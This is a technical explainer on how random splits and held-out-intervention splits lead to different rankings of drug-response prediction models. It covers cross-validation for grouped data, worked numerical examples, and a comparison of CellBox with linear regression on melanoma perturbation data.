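# Held-out interventions versus random splits: how the test design decides which predictive model looks better

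## What do a random split and a held-out-intervention split each measure?

An intervention is a deliberate change to a system, such as giving a dose of a drug or knocking out (switching off) a gene. Laboratories apply thousands of interventions to living cells, and researchers train predictive models on the results. These models predict an outcome, such as the share of cells that survive, from a description of the intervention and its context, which is the cell line, tissue or patient that receives it. A cell line is a population of cells, often from a tumour, that laboratories keep growing for experiments.

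Researchers test a predictive model on data kept out of its training. A random split selects the test data by chance from all the measurements, so the same intervention usually appears in both the training data and the test data. This measures how well the model predicts further results for interventions it was trained on. A held-out-intervention split keeps every measurement of certain interventions out of training, so it measures how well the model predicts the effects of interventions for which it had no results. A model that scores better than another on one test can score worse on the other.

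### A small example

Suppose a laboratory tests each of four drugs twice on each of three cell lines and records the percentage of cells that survive. The numbers are invented.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10, **14** | 20, 16 | **30**, 30 |
| Drug B | 38, 42 | 50, **50** | 60, 60 |
| Drug C | **72**, 76 | 84, 80 | 92, **88** |
| Drug D | 30, 34 | **40**, 36 | 48, 52 |

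A random split might put the six measurements in bold in the test set. For each one, the training data would still contain the other measurement of the same drug on the same cell line. A lookup table that returns that other measurement as its prediction is never wrong by more than four points, even though it contains no chemistry or biology.

Holding out drug D instead makes the whole bottom row the test set. The lookup table has no entry for D. A mean baseline, which returns only averages from the training data, can still predict each cell line's average survival under drugs A, B and C (42, 50 and 60 percent for the three lines). These predictions are about ten points too high, because D kills more cells than the other three drugs do on average. To do better, a model needs a descriptor of D, such as its chemical structure or known target, and it must have learned from the other drugs how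 that descriptor relates to survival.

Repeated measurements are common in real screens. In *Predicting Synergism of Cancer Drug Combinations Using NCI-ALMANAC Data*, Sidorov, Naulaerts and colleagues (2019) found that one screening centre in a large US National Cancer Institute screen had tested each single drug 3.77 times per cell line on average, and another 7.13 times. Many researchers merge the repeats, or split the data by drug and cell line together, so that both measurements of drug A on line 1 go to the same side. Either way, a model tested on drug A and line 1 has not trained on a repeat of that measurement, but it has still trained on results for A on lines 2 and 3, which already show that A is potent.

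### Three scores

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predictions and measurements. In the example, it is about 11 for the lookup table on the random split and about 119 for the cell-line averages on drug D.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the test set's own mean. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts that mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The lookup table scores 0.98, and the cell-line averages score −0.98.

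Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant offset does not affect it. The cell-line averages have a correlation of 0.96 on drug D, despite their negative R², because they rank the three cell lines correctly.

R² and correlation also depend on how much the outcomes in the test set vary, which makes them poorly suited to comparing different test sets. In an example from a leukaemia cell line, Sidorov and colleagues found a root mean squared error of 41 for the quarter of predictions that their method marked as most reliable, against 80 for the whole test set. Neither R² nor correlation reflected this improvement, because the outcomes in that quarter varied much less.

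### Training, validation and cross-validation

Researchers fit the model on a training set, choose its settings (such as the size of a neural network) on a validation set, and score the finished model on a test set. Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023), in *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*, divided their data among these sets in a 3:1:1 ratio. If information from the test set reaches the model during training, tuning or model selection, which is called leakage, the score comes out too high.

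*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off in splitting the data only once. A large test set leaves too little data for training, so the model looks worse than it would if trained on all the data, while a small test set gives a noisy estimate of performance. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the data into k parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has served once as the test set. They then average the k scores. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the extreme case, each fold is a single measurement.

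Ordinary k-fold cross-validation assigns measurements to folds at random, so it is a random split carried out k times. Two variants keep groups together:

- Grouped k-fold assigns whole groups to the folds. With drugs as the groups and k = 2, the example might have A and C in one fold and B and D in the other.
- Leave-one-group-out makes each group a fold of its own. With drugs as the groups it becomes leave-one-drug-out, which takes four rounds in the example.

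Both are held-out-intervention splits when the groups are interventions. The choice between them is a matter of design and cost.

Researchers can also use cross-validation to choose a model's settings, but the best score is then no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data. Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) warn in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* that the bias grows with the number of alternatives tried. They used nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop picks the settings using only the training folds and an outer loop provides the score.

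### The quantity behind each score

A simple statistical model makes the difference exact. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, write each measurement as a sum of three parts. With drugs as the groups, it reads:

outcome = part predictable from the descriptors + *b* + noise

Here *b* is the drug's own deviation. It is drawn once for each drug, with variance σ²_b, and stays the same in every measurement of that drug. The noise is drawn separately for each measurement, with variance σ²_e.

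If a drug occurs in training, a model can estimate *b* from that drug's results. This is identity information, which comes only from earlier results of the same drug. If the descriptor part and *b* were both known exactly, the expected squared error would be σ²_e. For a drug outside the training data, *b* is unknown and independent of everything in training, so even a model that gets the descriptor part exactly right has an expected squared error of σ²_b + σ²_e.

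The two designs therefore estimate two different averages:

- A random split estimates the expected error on a new measurement of a known intervention.
- A held-out-intervention split estimates the expected error on an intervention drawn from the wider population of interventions, of which the tested ones are a sample.

In real data, identity information can account for a large share of a model's score on a random split. Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, tested mean baselines on CTRPv2, a large public screen of cancer cell lines. Predicting each drug's training average gave an R² of 0.675 on a random split. Adding an average effect for each cell line raised it to 0.736.

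Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that, ignoring the slight difference in training-set size, cross-validation is unbiased whenever the left-out fold has the same statistical relation to the remaining data as future cases will have to the full training set, even if the data are not independent. A random split is therefore the correct test for someone who will predict new measurements of known drugs, and Hornung and colleagues give the same advice. Many statisticians regard random cross-validation as a mistake for grouped data, and *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) calls it generally over-optimistic for models of such data. Rabinowicz and Rosset object that this view is too sweeping.

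The gap between the two estimates depends on the data. Hornung and colleagues simulated grouped data and scored linear models and random forests (averages of many decision trees) with both random and grouped cross-validation. When the input features varied freely within groups, random folds gave only slightly lower errors than grouped folds, and only when there were 10 groups rather than 50. When one feature was constant within each group, random folds gave much lower errors in many settings. Drug data resemble the second case because a drug's chemical structure is the same in every measurement of that drug. A flexible model can therefore use the structure to identify the drug and reproduce its past results.

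The unit of sampling also changes, from curves to drugs. CTRPv2 contains about 400,000 dose-response curves, but Bernett and colleagues point out that they come from only 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. An estimate of the error on new drugs therefore has a sample size of 545, however many curves each drug has.

### Four cases for drugs and cell lines

A drug-response measurement involves a drug and a cell line, and either can be new. This gives four cases, each with several names in the literature.

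| Test measurement | Names | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Known drug, known cell line | leave-pairs-out, mixed-set, random | Filling gaps in a screen |
| Known drug, new cell line | leave-cell-line-out, cell-blind, cancer-blind | Choosing among existing drugs for a new patient |
| New drug, known cell line | leave-drug-out, drug-blind | Screening a new compound by computer |
| New drug, new cell line | completely blind, disjoint, joint | Predicting a new compound's effect on a new patient's tumour |

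Gap-filling is a real need. In *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction*, Sada Del Real, Swamy and colleagues (2026) worked with 561 cell lines and 238 drugs from a public screen. About 26,000 of the possible pairs (19.5 percent) had no measurement. *Computational-experimental approach to drug-target interaction mapping* calls the same task for drugs and proteins "bioactivity imputation" and separates it from the case of a new drug.

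Testing on combinations in which both parts are new leaves the most data unused. In the small example, holding out drug D and line 3 together leaves two test measurements, both of D on line 3. Training can use only the twelve measurements of A, B and C on lines 1 and 2. The other ten involve either D or line 3, so neither training nor testing can use them. For this case, Pahikkala and colleagues, who call the four cases S1 to S4, divided both the drugs and the protein targets into thirds, which gives nine blocks. Each block served once as the test set, and in each round four-ninths of the table was available for training and another four-ninths was unused.

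"LTO" means leave-tissue-out to Bernett and colleagues, who withhold every cell line from one tissue, but leave-target-out to Pahikkala and colleagues. Branson, Cutillas and Bessant (2025), in *Understanding the sources of performance in deep drug response models*, recommend the random split for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, whereas Bernett and colleagues recommend leave-tissue-out. Both can be right, because the appropriate split depends on what the screen includes. If it already includes the cancer in question, repurposing means predicting missing drug responses within the screen, which a random split tests. If it includes no cell line from that tissue, the test should also use a tissue withheld from training.

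Authors do not always report how their models perform on the harder cases. Sada Del Real and colleagues list 24 published models, 12 of which were reported with a test on withheld drugs. Some of the others cannot be tested this way because they do not use drug descriptors as input.

### Combinations of interventions

When an intervention has two parts, such as two drugs given together, a pair can be new even if both of its members appear in the training set. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* distinguishes random, one-unseen and both-unseen tests. For protein pairs, *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* labels a test pair C1, C2 or C3 if it shares both, one or neither of its members, respectively, with the training set.

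Predicting the effect of an unseen pair of familiar drugs is usually easier than predicting the effect of a pair that includes a new drug. Sidorov and colleagues trained models of synergy, the extra effect of two drugs beyond the sum of their separate effects, for each of 60 cell lines. When they withheld a random tenth of the drug pairs, the median Pearson correlation across cell lines was 0.641. When they instead withheld all pairs containing one drug at a time, the correlation was at least 0.5 for half of the left-out drugs and at least 0.3 for three quarters. The drop was probably modest partly because the other drug in each pair was in the training data. Results varied much more between individual drugs than these figures show. The median correlation was 0.82 for pairs with imatinib, which has several related drugs in the screen, and −0.28 for pairs with arsenic trioxide, which resembles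 no other drug there.

*Learning drug synergy through environment-conditioned feature modulation* also reports a gap for a more recent synergy model. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is 0.91 for unseen combinations and just over 0.81 for unseen drugs.

*scDFM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference by testing a model on two splits of a gene dataset. Biologists had raised the activity of single genes and of gene pairs, then measured the activity of other genes. In the "additive" split, every test pair was new, but both of its genes had appeared alone in training. Adding the two single-gene effects gave a mean squared error of 0.00448, better than most of the trained models, while the paper's own model reached 0.00315. The "holdout" split excluded certain genes from training, both alone and in pairs, so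 at least one of the effects needed for the sum was missing. The model's error on pairs rose to 0.0047. The raw errors are not strictly comparable because the test pairs differ between the splits. As a share of the error from a baseline that predicts no effect, the model's error was 17 percent in the additive split and 23 percent in the holdout split.

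## Why can the ranking of two models reverse?

The ranking of two models can reverse when one relies more than the other on earlier results of the same intervention. A held-out-intervention split removes those results from the training data, and how much a model's performance drops depends on which parts of a measurement it can still predict.

### The parts of a measurement

Statisticians divide a measurement into five parts:

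outcome = overall mean + intervention effect + context effect + interaction + noise

The intervention effect is a drug's average minus the overall mean, and the context effect is a cell line's average minus the overall mean. The interaction is the extra effect of this drug on this cell line that the two averages don't account for. Noise differs between repeats.

In the four-drug example above, the overall mean of 48, drug A's effect of −28 and line 1's effect of −8.5 add up to 11.5. The two measurements of A on line 1 average 12, so the interaction is 0.5. The noise is −2 in one measurement and +2 in the other.

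A model learns a term by identity if it can estimate the term from earlier results for the same drug, cell line or pair. It must infer the other terms from descriptors.

| Test measurement | Terms learned by identity | Terms left to descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of a measured pair | Drug effect, line effect, interaction | None |
| New pair of a known drug and a known line | Drug effect, line effect, sometimes part of the interaction | The rest of the interaction |
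| Known drug, new line | Drug effect | Line effect, interaction |
| New drug, known line | Line effect | Drug effect, interaction |
| New drug, new line | None | All three |

The CTRPv2 baselines of Bernett and colleagues suggest that the drug effect is by far the largest of these terms, while interaction and noise together account for about a quarter of the variance. Holding out a drug therefore prevents a model from learning that drug's effect directly.

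### A lookup table against a descriptor model

In a hypothetical screen with a single context, only intervention effects (variance 4) and noise (variance 1) remain. The laboratory has measured each training intervention four times.

Model M is a lookup table that stores each intervention's mean. Model F uses a descriptor that explains half the variance of the effects, and for now it knows the relation between descriptor and effect exactly. Their expected squared errors are as follows:

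- On a known intervention, M cannot predict the noise in the new measurement (1), and its stored mean contains some noise as well (1/4). Its error is 1.25.
- On a known intervention, F misses half the effect variance (2) and the noise (1). Its error is 3.
- On a new intervention, M has no entry and returns the overall mean. It misses the whole effect (4) and the noise (1), so its error is 5, or slightly more because M must estimate the overall mean too.
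- On a new intervention, F makes the same kind of prediction as before, and its error is still 3.

M wins by 1.25 to 3 on known interventions and loses by 5 to 3 on new ones.

M predicts known interventions better than F if the noise left in its stored means is smaller than the effect variance that F's descriptor misses. F predicts new interventions better if its descriptor explains any of the effect variance. With these numbers, the ranking reverses unless the descriptor explains more than 94 percent of that variance. If the laboratory had measured each intervention only once, the threshold would be 75 percent. More repeats therefore make a reversal more likely, because they improve M but not F.

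A single model can also do well on both tests. It can start from F's prediction and, for a known intervention, add an estimate of how far that intervention departs from what its descriptor would predict. Statisticians call this a mixed model. In the example, its error is 1.22 on known interventions, slightly lower than M's, and 3 on new ones, the same as F's.

### The cost of estimating F

In practice, F has to estimate the relation between descriptors and effects. Suppose it uses least squares with *d* descriptors that together explain half the effect variance, and the training data contain *G* interventions. F then has only *G* independent examples, however often the laboratory measured each intervention. Each intervention's mean differs from the part that descriptors can predict by the intervention's own deviation (variance 2) and averaged noise (variance 0.25), for a total variance of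 2.25.

For *n* independent examples with unexplained variance σ² and normally distributed descriptors, *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives the expected squared error of least squares on a new case:

σ² × (1 + *d* / (*n* − *d* − 1))

The second term is the error from estimating the coefficients. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof of the same result. The errors in the coefficients depend on the inverse of the descriptors' sample covariance matrix. On average, this inverse is too large by a factor of *n* / (*n* − *d* − 1), which grows without limit as the number of descriptors approaches the number of examples.

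The formula gives F an error of 3 + 2.25*d* / (*G* − *d* − 1) on a single measurement of a new intervention. This is below the overall mean's error of 5 only if *G* is greater than 1 + 2.125*d*. F therefore needs at least 23 training interventions to beat the overall mean with 10 descriptors, and at least 214 with 100 descriptors.

On known interventions the number of descriptors has the opposite effect. The fitted coefficients absorb part of each training intervention's own deviation, which helps with further measurements of that intervention. F's error there is 3 − 1.75*d* / *G*. With 10 descriptors the errors are:

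| Training interventions | F, known interventions | F, new interventions | Overall mean, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.83 | 8.63 | 5 |
| 23 | 2.24 | 4.88 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.65 | 3.58 | 5 |
| 200 | 2.91 | 3.12 | 5 |

With 15 training interventions, F easily beats the overall mean on a random split but loses to it badly on new interventions. M predicts the overall mean for any new intervention, so it now beats F on both tests, whereas it lost to a perfectly estimated F on new interventions. A descriptor model may therefore lose to a mean baseline on unseen drugs even if the descriptors are informative, because the screen contains too few drugs to learn from them.

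*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives formulas for calculating, before a study begins, how many cases it needs. They include an efficiency factor, which falls below 1 when a few cases have descriptor values far from the rest. With interventions as the cases, F's descriptors explain 47 percent of the variance in the means (2 out of 4.25). If the descriptor values are evenly spread, 10 descriptors then require 25 interventions under Tipton's formula. In one of Tipton's designs with skewed and correlated descriptors, the factor was 0.549, which would raise the requirement to 35. Leave-one-out prediction by least squares is impossible when a category has only one member. For example, if a drug is the only one of its class, leaving it out removes all the data for estimating the class's coefficient.

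Correlation can hide a model's failure to predict better than the overall mean. By Tipton's formulas, if F only just matched the overall mean in squared error, its predictions would still have a correlation of about 0.47 with the outcomes, because they would move in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

F's error is higher on new interventions because F has no results for the drug itself and because the drug's descriptor values did not occur in training. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish between predicting a fresh outcome at descriptor values that occurred in training and predicting one at new values. They prove that least squares never does better at new values, whatever the true relation. With 10 descriptors and 30 training interventions, F's error is 2.42 for a known drug and 4.18 for an untested drug with new descriptor values.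 It would be 3.75 for an untested drug with the same descriptors as a training drug. About three quarters of the increase therefore comes from having no results for the drug, and the rest from the new descriptor values.

### Which models each design favours

Lookup tables gain the most from a random split, and matrix factorisation gains in a similar way. It gives every drug and every cell line a short list of numbers, fits these to the measured pairs, and predicts the result for a missing pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If drugs A and B had similar results on ten cell lines, B's result on an eleventh helps to predict A's. The method can therefore learn part of the interaction between drug and cell line without descriptors, which makes it well suited to filling gaps in a screen. A new drug has no fitted list, and if the model substitutes the average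 list, its predictions for that drug depend only on the cell line.

A flexible model can behave like a lookup table, whatever its architecture, if it has identity labels, meaning one input per drug that is switched on only for that drug. Training never adjusts the weight of a label that is absent from the training data, so a new drug's label contributes nothing useful. Detailed descriptors can have the same effect. When F has as many descriptors as there are training interventions, it becomes a lookup table even though all its inputs describe chemistry, and its error on known interventions is 3 − 1.75 = 1.25, the same as M's.

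Models with few descriptors relative to the number of training interventions look weak on a random split because they cannot fit each drug's deviation from what its descriptors predict. For the same reason, their accuracy drops little when the drug is new. Held-out interventions favour these models if the descriptors are informative and the training set is large enough.

Some causal models represent a cell as a network of variables, such as protein levels, and learn how each variable affects the others. They treat a drug as a change to its known targets and calculate how that change affects the rest of the network. CellBox, which the next section compares with linear regression, is one such model. These models can predict the effects of a new drug without fitting coefficients for it, provided that other interventions in the training data have shown how its targets influence the rest of the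 cell. This gives them an advantage on held-out interventions when the target lists are correct. If a drug also acts on proteins missing from its list, the model cannot correct its predictions even with many measurements of that drug, which puts it at a disadvantage on a random split.

Mean baselines can do well on either test, depending on what they average. Drug averages are strong on a random split. On new drugs, cell-line averages are hard to beat when there are few training drugs, because estimating them adds almost no error. A descriptor model beats them only if its descriptors reduce prediction error by more than estimating their coefficients increases it.

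### Tuning on a random split

If the validation data come from a random split, researchers tend to choose a model that is too flexible for new interventions.

Suppose there are 30 training interventions and the researcher must choose how many descriptors F should use. Only the first two descriptors carry useful information.

| Descriptors used | Error on known interventions | Error on new interventions |
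|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.88 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 2.42 | 4.18 |
| 25 | 1.54 | 17.06 |

A random split favours 25 descriptors, because the irrelevant ones help to tell the training drugs apart. Held-out interventions favour 2.

The same thing happens with regularisation, which limits flexibility by penalising large coefficients. In ridge regression, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Tipton's formula for the best penalty is *p*(1 − ρ²)/ρ², where *p* is the number of descriptors and ρ² is the share of variance they explain. It assumes that the descriptors' effects are drawn at random from a common distribution. For 10 descriptors that together explain 47 percent of the variance, the best penalty for new interventions is 11.25. Minimising the error on known interventions instead gives a penalty of about 0.94 if the descriptors are uncorrelated, which is one twelfth as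 strong. On a random split, fitting a drug's own deviation improves the predictions, and the only unwanted variation is the averaged noise, with variance 0.25. When the model predicts a new drug, the training drugs' deviations are unwanted too, which raises the unwanted variance to 2.25.

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, found this tendency in simulations. They generated body masses for 50 species as a curve in latitude, with closely related species departing from the curve in similar ways. They used several methods to choose among eight curves of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation, leave-one-out cross-validation and ordinary regression found the right complexity in 12 to 18 percent of the simulations, and more often chose a curve that was too complex. Generalised least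 squares, a regression method that accounts for relatedness, was right in 60 percent. Cross-validation that kept related species together also did well.

Shortcuts that avoid refitting the model can also fail. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that generalised cross-validation, a standard way to choose the ridge penalty from a single fit, misjudges the error on new data when the samples are correlated. The paper's corrected version works if the unexplained parts of the outcomes have the same correlations as the inputs. Drug screens usually violate this condition, because the descriptors are identical in every measurement of a drug but the unexplained parts are only partly shared. In a screen with one context, averaging the repeats so that each drug contributes one row avoids this problem.

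Poor tuning can change a ranking. If one research group tunes its model on a random split and another tunes its model on withheld drugs, the results of a later test on new drugs depend on how the models were tuned as well as on the models themselves.

### Cross-validation for correlated data

Statisticians usually call the interventions groups or clusters, and measurements from the same group are correlated because they share that group's effect.

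Rabinowicz and Rosset calculate how much this matters for linear models, including least squares and ridge regression. When future cases come from new, independent groups, ordinary cross-validation underestimates the error by twice the average covariance between each measurement and its prediction. Adding this amount to the cross-validation score corrects it without changing the split. In a simulation with 400 measurements, the corrected score averaged 60.14 when the variances had to be estimated, against a true error of 60.00. Its standard deviation was 12 to 13, however, so the score from any one dataset could be far off.

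The correction assumes that the model applies the same rule to known and new groups, which is true of F but not of M. For M the covariance is 4, the variance of the shared effect, so the corrected error is 1.25 + 2 × 4 = 9.25. M would have this error if it used one drug's stored mean to predict an unrelated drug. For a new drug, M instead predicts the overall mean and has an error of 5, which a test on held-out interventions measures directly.

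An error in the scores changes the ranking only if it differs enough between models. In the example, the random split understates M's error on new interventions by 3.75 but does not understate that of a perfectly estimated F. Rabinowicz and Rosset also simulated the choice among eight models. For mixed models, which use the estimated group effects to predict, the corrected score picked the best model more often than ordinary cross-validation did. For generalised least squares, which predicts without those effects, the two scores did equally well.

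The ranking reversed in a study of 737,577 purchases by 5,891 customers of a shop. The study trained three models on 100 customers and tested them on 900 others, and repeated this 50 times. The smallest model used only the product category. The other two added customer characteristics such as age, gender and marital status, and the largest also included occupation and city. The smallest model predicted new customers' purchases best, but ordinary cross-validation chose a larger one. The likely reason is that these characteristics stay the same across a customer's purchases, so among only 100 customers they partly identify the individual.

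Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, report a sharper reversal. They reanalysed the aptitude test scores of 295 Dutch students with nine models that give each student an unobserved ability. They compared the models using the deviance information criterion, which estimates the error on new data without a test set. One version of the criterion estimates the error on further scores from the same students, and another estimates it on scores from new students. Two models were the worst by the same-student version and the best by the new-student version. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because repeated runs of one model gave noticeably different values and the criterion is a poor approximation in the same-student case.

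The Akaike information criterion, another common tool for choosing models, also has two versions. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) reports a proof that, with many groups, one version is equivalent to testing on single held-out observations and the other to testing on whole held-out groups. A researcher who accepts a program's default criterion may therefore choose one of the two test designs without noticing.

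Bayesian software can approximate leave-one-group-out cross-validation by reweighting a single fit to all the data as if one group were missing. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, explain that this is often unreliable because the fitted effect of the missing group already reflects that group's results. The estimates became much more reliable when they averaged over the effects that a new group might have.

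Ordinary cross-validation correctly estimates error on new measurements of the same drugs on the same cell lines, in similar proportions. M's error on such measurements is 1.25, and M is the better model for them. A random split also gives nearly the right error on new drugs for a model that cannot fit the drugs' own deviations, such as F with 10 descriptors and 200 training drugs (2.91 against 3.12). It can still rank the two models wrongly because it underestimates M's error.

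Roberts and colleagues accept that random cross-validation may be fair when a model will predict for the individuals or groups it was trained on. They still recommend keeping groups together wherever the data have such structure, partly because they also want to identify causal predictors. Rabinowicz and Rosset cite them as an example of the mistaken view that ordinary cross-validation never suits correlated data, but the disagreement is narrower than that.

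Repeating a random split does not help when the aim is to predict new interventions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that repetition makes a score depend less on one arbitrary division of the data but cannot correct for splitting by the wrong unit. A hundred random splits would estimate M's 1.25 more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 5.

Leaving out whole groups also has weaknesses. Rabinowicz and Rosset note that the score can be biased when groups differ greatly in size or in their distributions. Roberts and colleagues warn that holding out a block can remove a whole range of descriptor values from training, which makes the test harder than the intended use. The test is easier than the intended use when the new interventions differ more from the training data than the held-out ones did, as a new class of drug might. Neither ordinary cross-validation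 nor Rabinowicz and Rosset's correction is valid in that case.

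## Can a causal model win when a whole drug is left out?

In theory, a causal model with correct drug targets has an advantage on unseen drugs. *Causal models and prediction in cell line perturbation experiments* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared one such model, CellBox, with linear regression on a random split and on leave-one-drug-out. In simulations, a causal model was clearly better on unseen drugs. On real data from melanoma cells, the two models performed equally, even though the regression assumed that the missing drug had no effect.

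### The melanoma data

The data come from Korkut, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Perturbation biology nominates upstream–downstream drug combinations in RAF inhibitor resistant melanoma cells*. They used one melanoma cell line, SkMel-133, which resists drugs that block the protein RAF. They treated the cells with 12 targeted drugs, singly and in pairs, which gave 89 conditions. In each condition they measured the levels of 138 proteins with an antibody array, along with five phenotypes (cell viability and four measures of cell-cycle arrest). They kept 82 of the 138 proteins for modelling and dropped those that barely responded to any treatment.

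Each condition therefore has 87 outcomes. Each outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between treated and untreated cells, so 0 means no change. The data cover only one cell line, so there is no context effect to learn, and everything a model can predict comes from the drugs.

### Two estimators from one model

Long and colleagues start from a single equation:

X = AX + g(D) + ε

X is the list of 87 responses and D is the list of drug doses. The matrix A contains the effect of each response on every other, such as how much one protein changes when another rises by one unit. g(D) is the direct effect of the drugs on their targets, and ε is everything unmeasured.

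X appears on both sides because proteins affect one another. Moving AX to the left and solving for X gives

X = (I − A)⁻¹ g(D) + (I − A)⁻¹ ε

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹, or T for short, contains total effects. It includes the direct influence of one protein on another and every indirect route through other proteins. The expected response to a treatment is T g(D).

If direct effects are proportional to dose, then g(D) = BD, where B lists each drug's targets and the strength of its effect on them. The expected response becomes TBD. There are two ways to estimate it:

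- Linear regression treats the product TB as one unknown matrix, R, and estimates it from doses and responses. Each column of R is the total effect of one drug on all 87 responses. The method needs no information about targets.
- The causal estimator takes B as known and estimates A, or equivalently T. It learns how responses affect one another, and it obtains a drug's total effect by passing the direct effect through that network.

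Both methods estimate the effects of interventions. The experimenters chose the doses, so the doses are independent of hidden influences such as temperature or the stage of the cell cycle. Those influences can therefore affect several proteins at once without biasing either estimate.

The difference matters when a test leaves out a drug. The drug's dose is then zero in every training condition, so any values in its column of R fit the training data equally well. A penalty on large coefficients sets the whole column to zero, so the model predicts that the drug has no effect. The causal estimator has no coefficient for the drug. It needs only the drug's entry in B, which comes from pharmacology, and an estimate of T, which can come from data on other drugs.

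### What the training drugs must cover

Without a penalty, the causal estimate is unique only if the matrix of direct effects g(D), with one row per training condition, has full column rank. Long and colleagues describe this as requiring the training drugs to directly target every response, but the drugs must also act on the responses in different proportions. If every drug that acts on one protein acts equally on another, no amount of data can separate the effects of the two proteins.

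A network of three proteins shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Suppose each unit increase in X1 raises X3 by 1.2 units, and each unit increase in X3 raises X4 by 2. No training drug acts on X3 directly, so X3 changes only when X1 does. A false network in which X1 raises X4 directly by 2.4, with no link from X3 to X4, fits the training data just as well. Both networks make the same predictions for every drug that acts on X1, so they score the same on a random split. For a new drug that raises X3 by 1, the true network predicts a rise of 2 in X4, while the false one predicts no change.

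A penalty on the total strength of the links favors one network over the other, but for reasons that have little to do with biology. Here it favors the true network, whose two links add up to 3.2, against 3.6 for the false one. If X1 raised X3 by only 0.6, the total would be 2.6 for the true network and 1.8 for the false one, so the penalty would favor the false network.

The melanoma data are far from meeting the rank condition. Twelve drugs can supply at most 12 independent patterns of direct effects, but the model has 87 responses. *Causal Models, Prediction, and Extrapolation in Cell Line Perturbation Experiments* (Long, Yang and Do, 2022), an earlier version of the study, states that the causal model therefore needs a penalty on this dataset, whereas regression does not.

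The number of unknowns also favours regression. It estimates 12 × 87 = 1,044 coefficients, while the full matrix A has 87² = 7,569 entries. CellBox rules out effects of the five phenotypes on the 82 proteins, which removes 410 entries and leaves 7,159. The whole dataset contains 89 × 87 = 7,743 measurements.

### Linear CellBox is the causal estimator

CellBox describes the cell with differential equations. Each response changes at a rate that depends on the weighted sum of the other responses plus the direct effect of the drugs, with the total passed through a curve that levels off at high values. A decay term pulls the response back towards its untreated level. The programme fits the weights so that the equations' steady state matches the measurements taken 24 hours after treatment.

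Long and colleagues proved that this model is equivalent to the causal estimator if a straight line replaces the levelling curve and the scaling factors in front of it equal 1. The equations then reduce to

dx/dt = Wx + g(D)

where W contains the weights, with the decay rates as negative numbers on its diagonal. The proof has three steps.

1. Treatment starts at x = 0, because the responses are changes from the untreated state. The solution at time t is x(t) = W⁻¹(e^(Wt) − I) g(D).
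2. Long and colleagues assume that W is negative definite, which ensures that the system settles down. The term e^(Wt) then shrinks to zero, and x approaches −W⁻¹ g(D).
3. Setting A = W + I gives I − A = −W, so −W⁻¹ is the same matrix as (I − A)⁻¹. CellBox penalises only the off-diagonal weights, and adding I changes only the diagonal. If the causal estimator uses the same penalty, the two methods minimise the same quantity and make the same predictions.

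The proof shows that linear CellBox needs the same information as the causal estimator, including correct drug targets. The version of CellBox in the melanoma comparison used a curve that levels off, so the exact equivalence does not apply, but that version still depends on the list of targets in the same way.

### A simulation with known answers

Long and colleagues simulated 15 drugs and five responses, X1 to X5. Each unit increase in X1 raises X2 by 1.6 and X3 by 1.2, each unit increase in X3 raises X4 by 2, and X5 has no links to the other responses. Five drugs each act on one response with strength 1. The other ten each act on two responses with strength 0.5, with one drug for each pair of responses. They simulated tests of all 105 pairs of drugs and added a little noise.

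If no training condition contains the drug that raises X1 by 1, the causal model starts with that direct effect and follows the links. X2 rises by 1.6 and X3 by 1.2, so X4 rises by 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. The model correctly predicts (1, 1.6, 1.2, 2.4, 0), while regression predicts (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The causal model can learn these links from drugs that share the target. One training drug raises X1 and X2 by 0.5 each, and its total effect is (0.5, 1.3, 0.6, 1.2, 0). A second raises only X2, and its total effect is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Doubling the first drug's effect and subtracting the second's gives (1, 1.6, 1.2, 2.4, 0), which is exactly the effect of the missing drug. This works only because B specifies which drugs share targets and in what proportions.

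*Causal Discovery and Prediction with Interventional Data* (Long, 2023) gives the scores for three settings. The error is the mean absolute difference between predictions and outcomes.

| Setting | Regression: correlation (error) | Causal model: correlation (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, correct targets | 0.974 (0.156) | 0.979 (0.143) |
| Random split, wrong target strengths | 0.974 (0.156) | 0.788 (0.433) |
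| One drug left out, correct targets | 0.845 (0.475) | 0.979 (0.140) |

With correct targets, the causal model was slightly better than regression even on the random split. It has only 25 unknowns here, compared with regression's 75, whereas in the melanoma data it had more unknowns than regression. Leaving out a drug tripled regression's error but had no visible effect on the causal model's.

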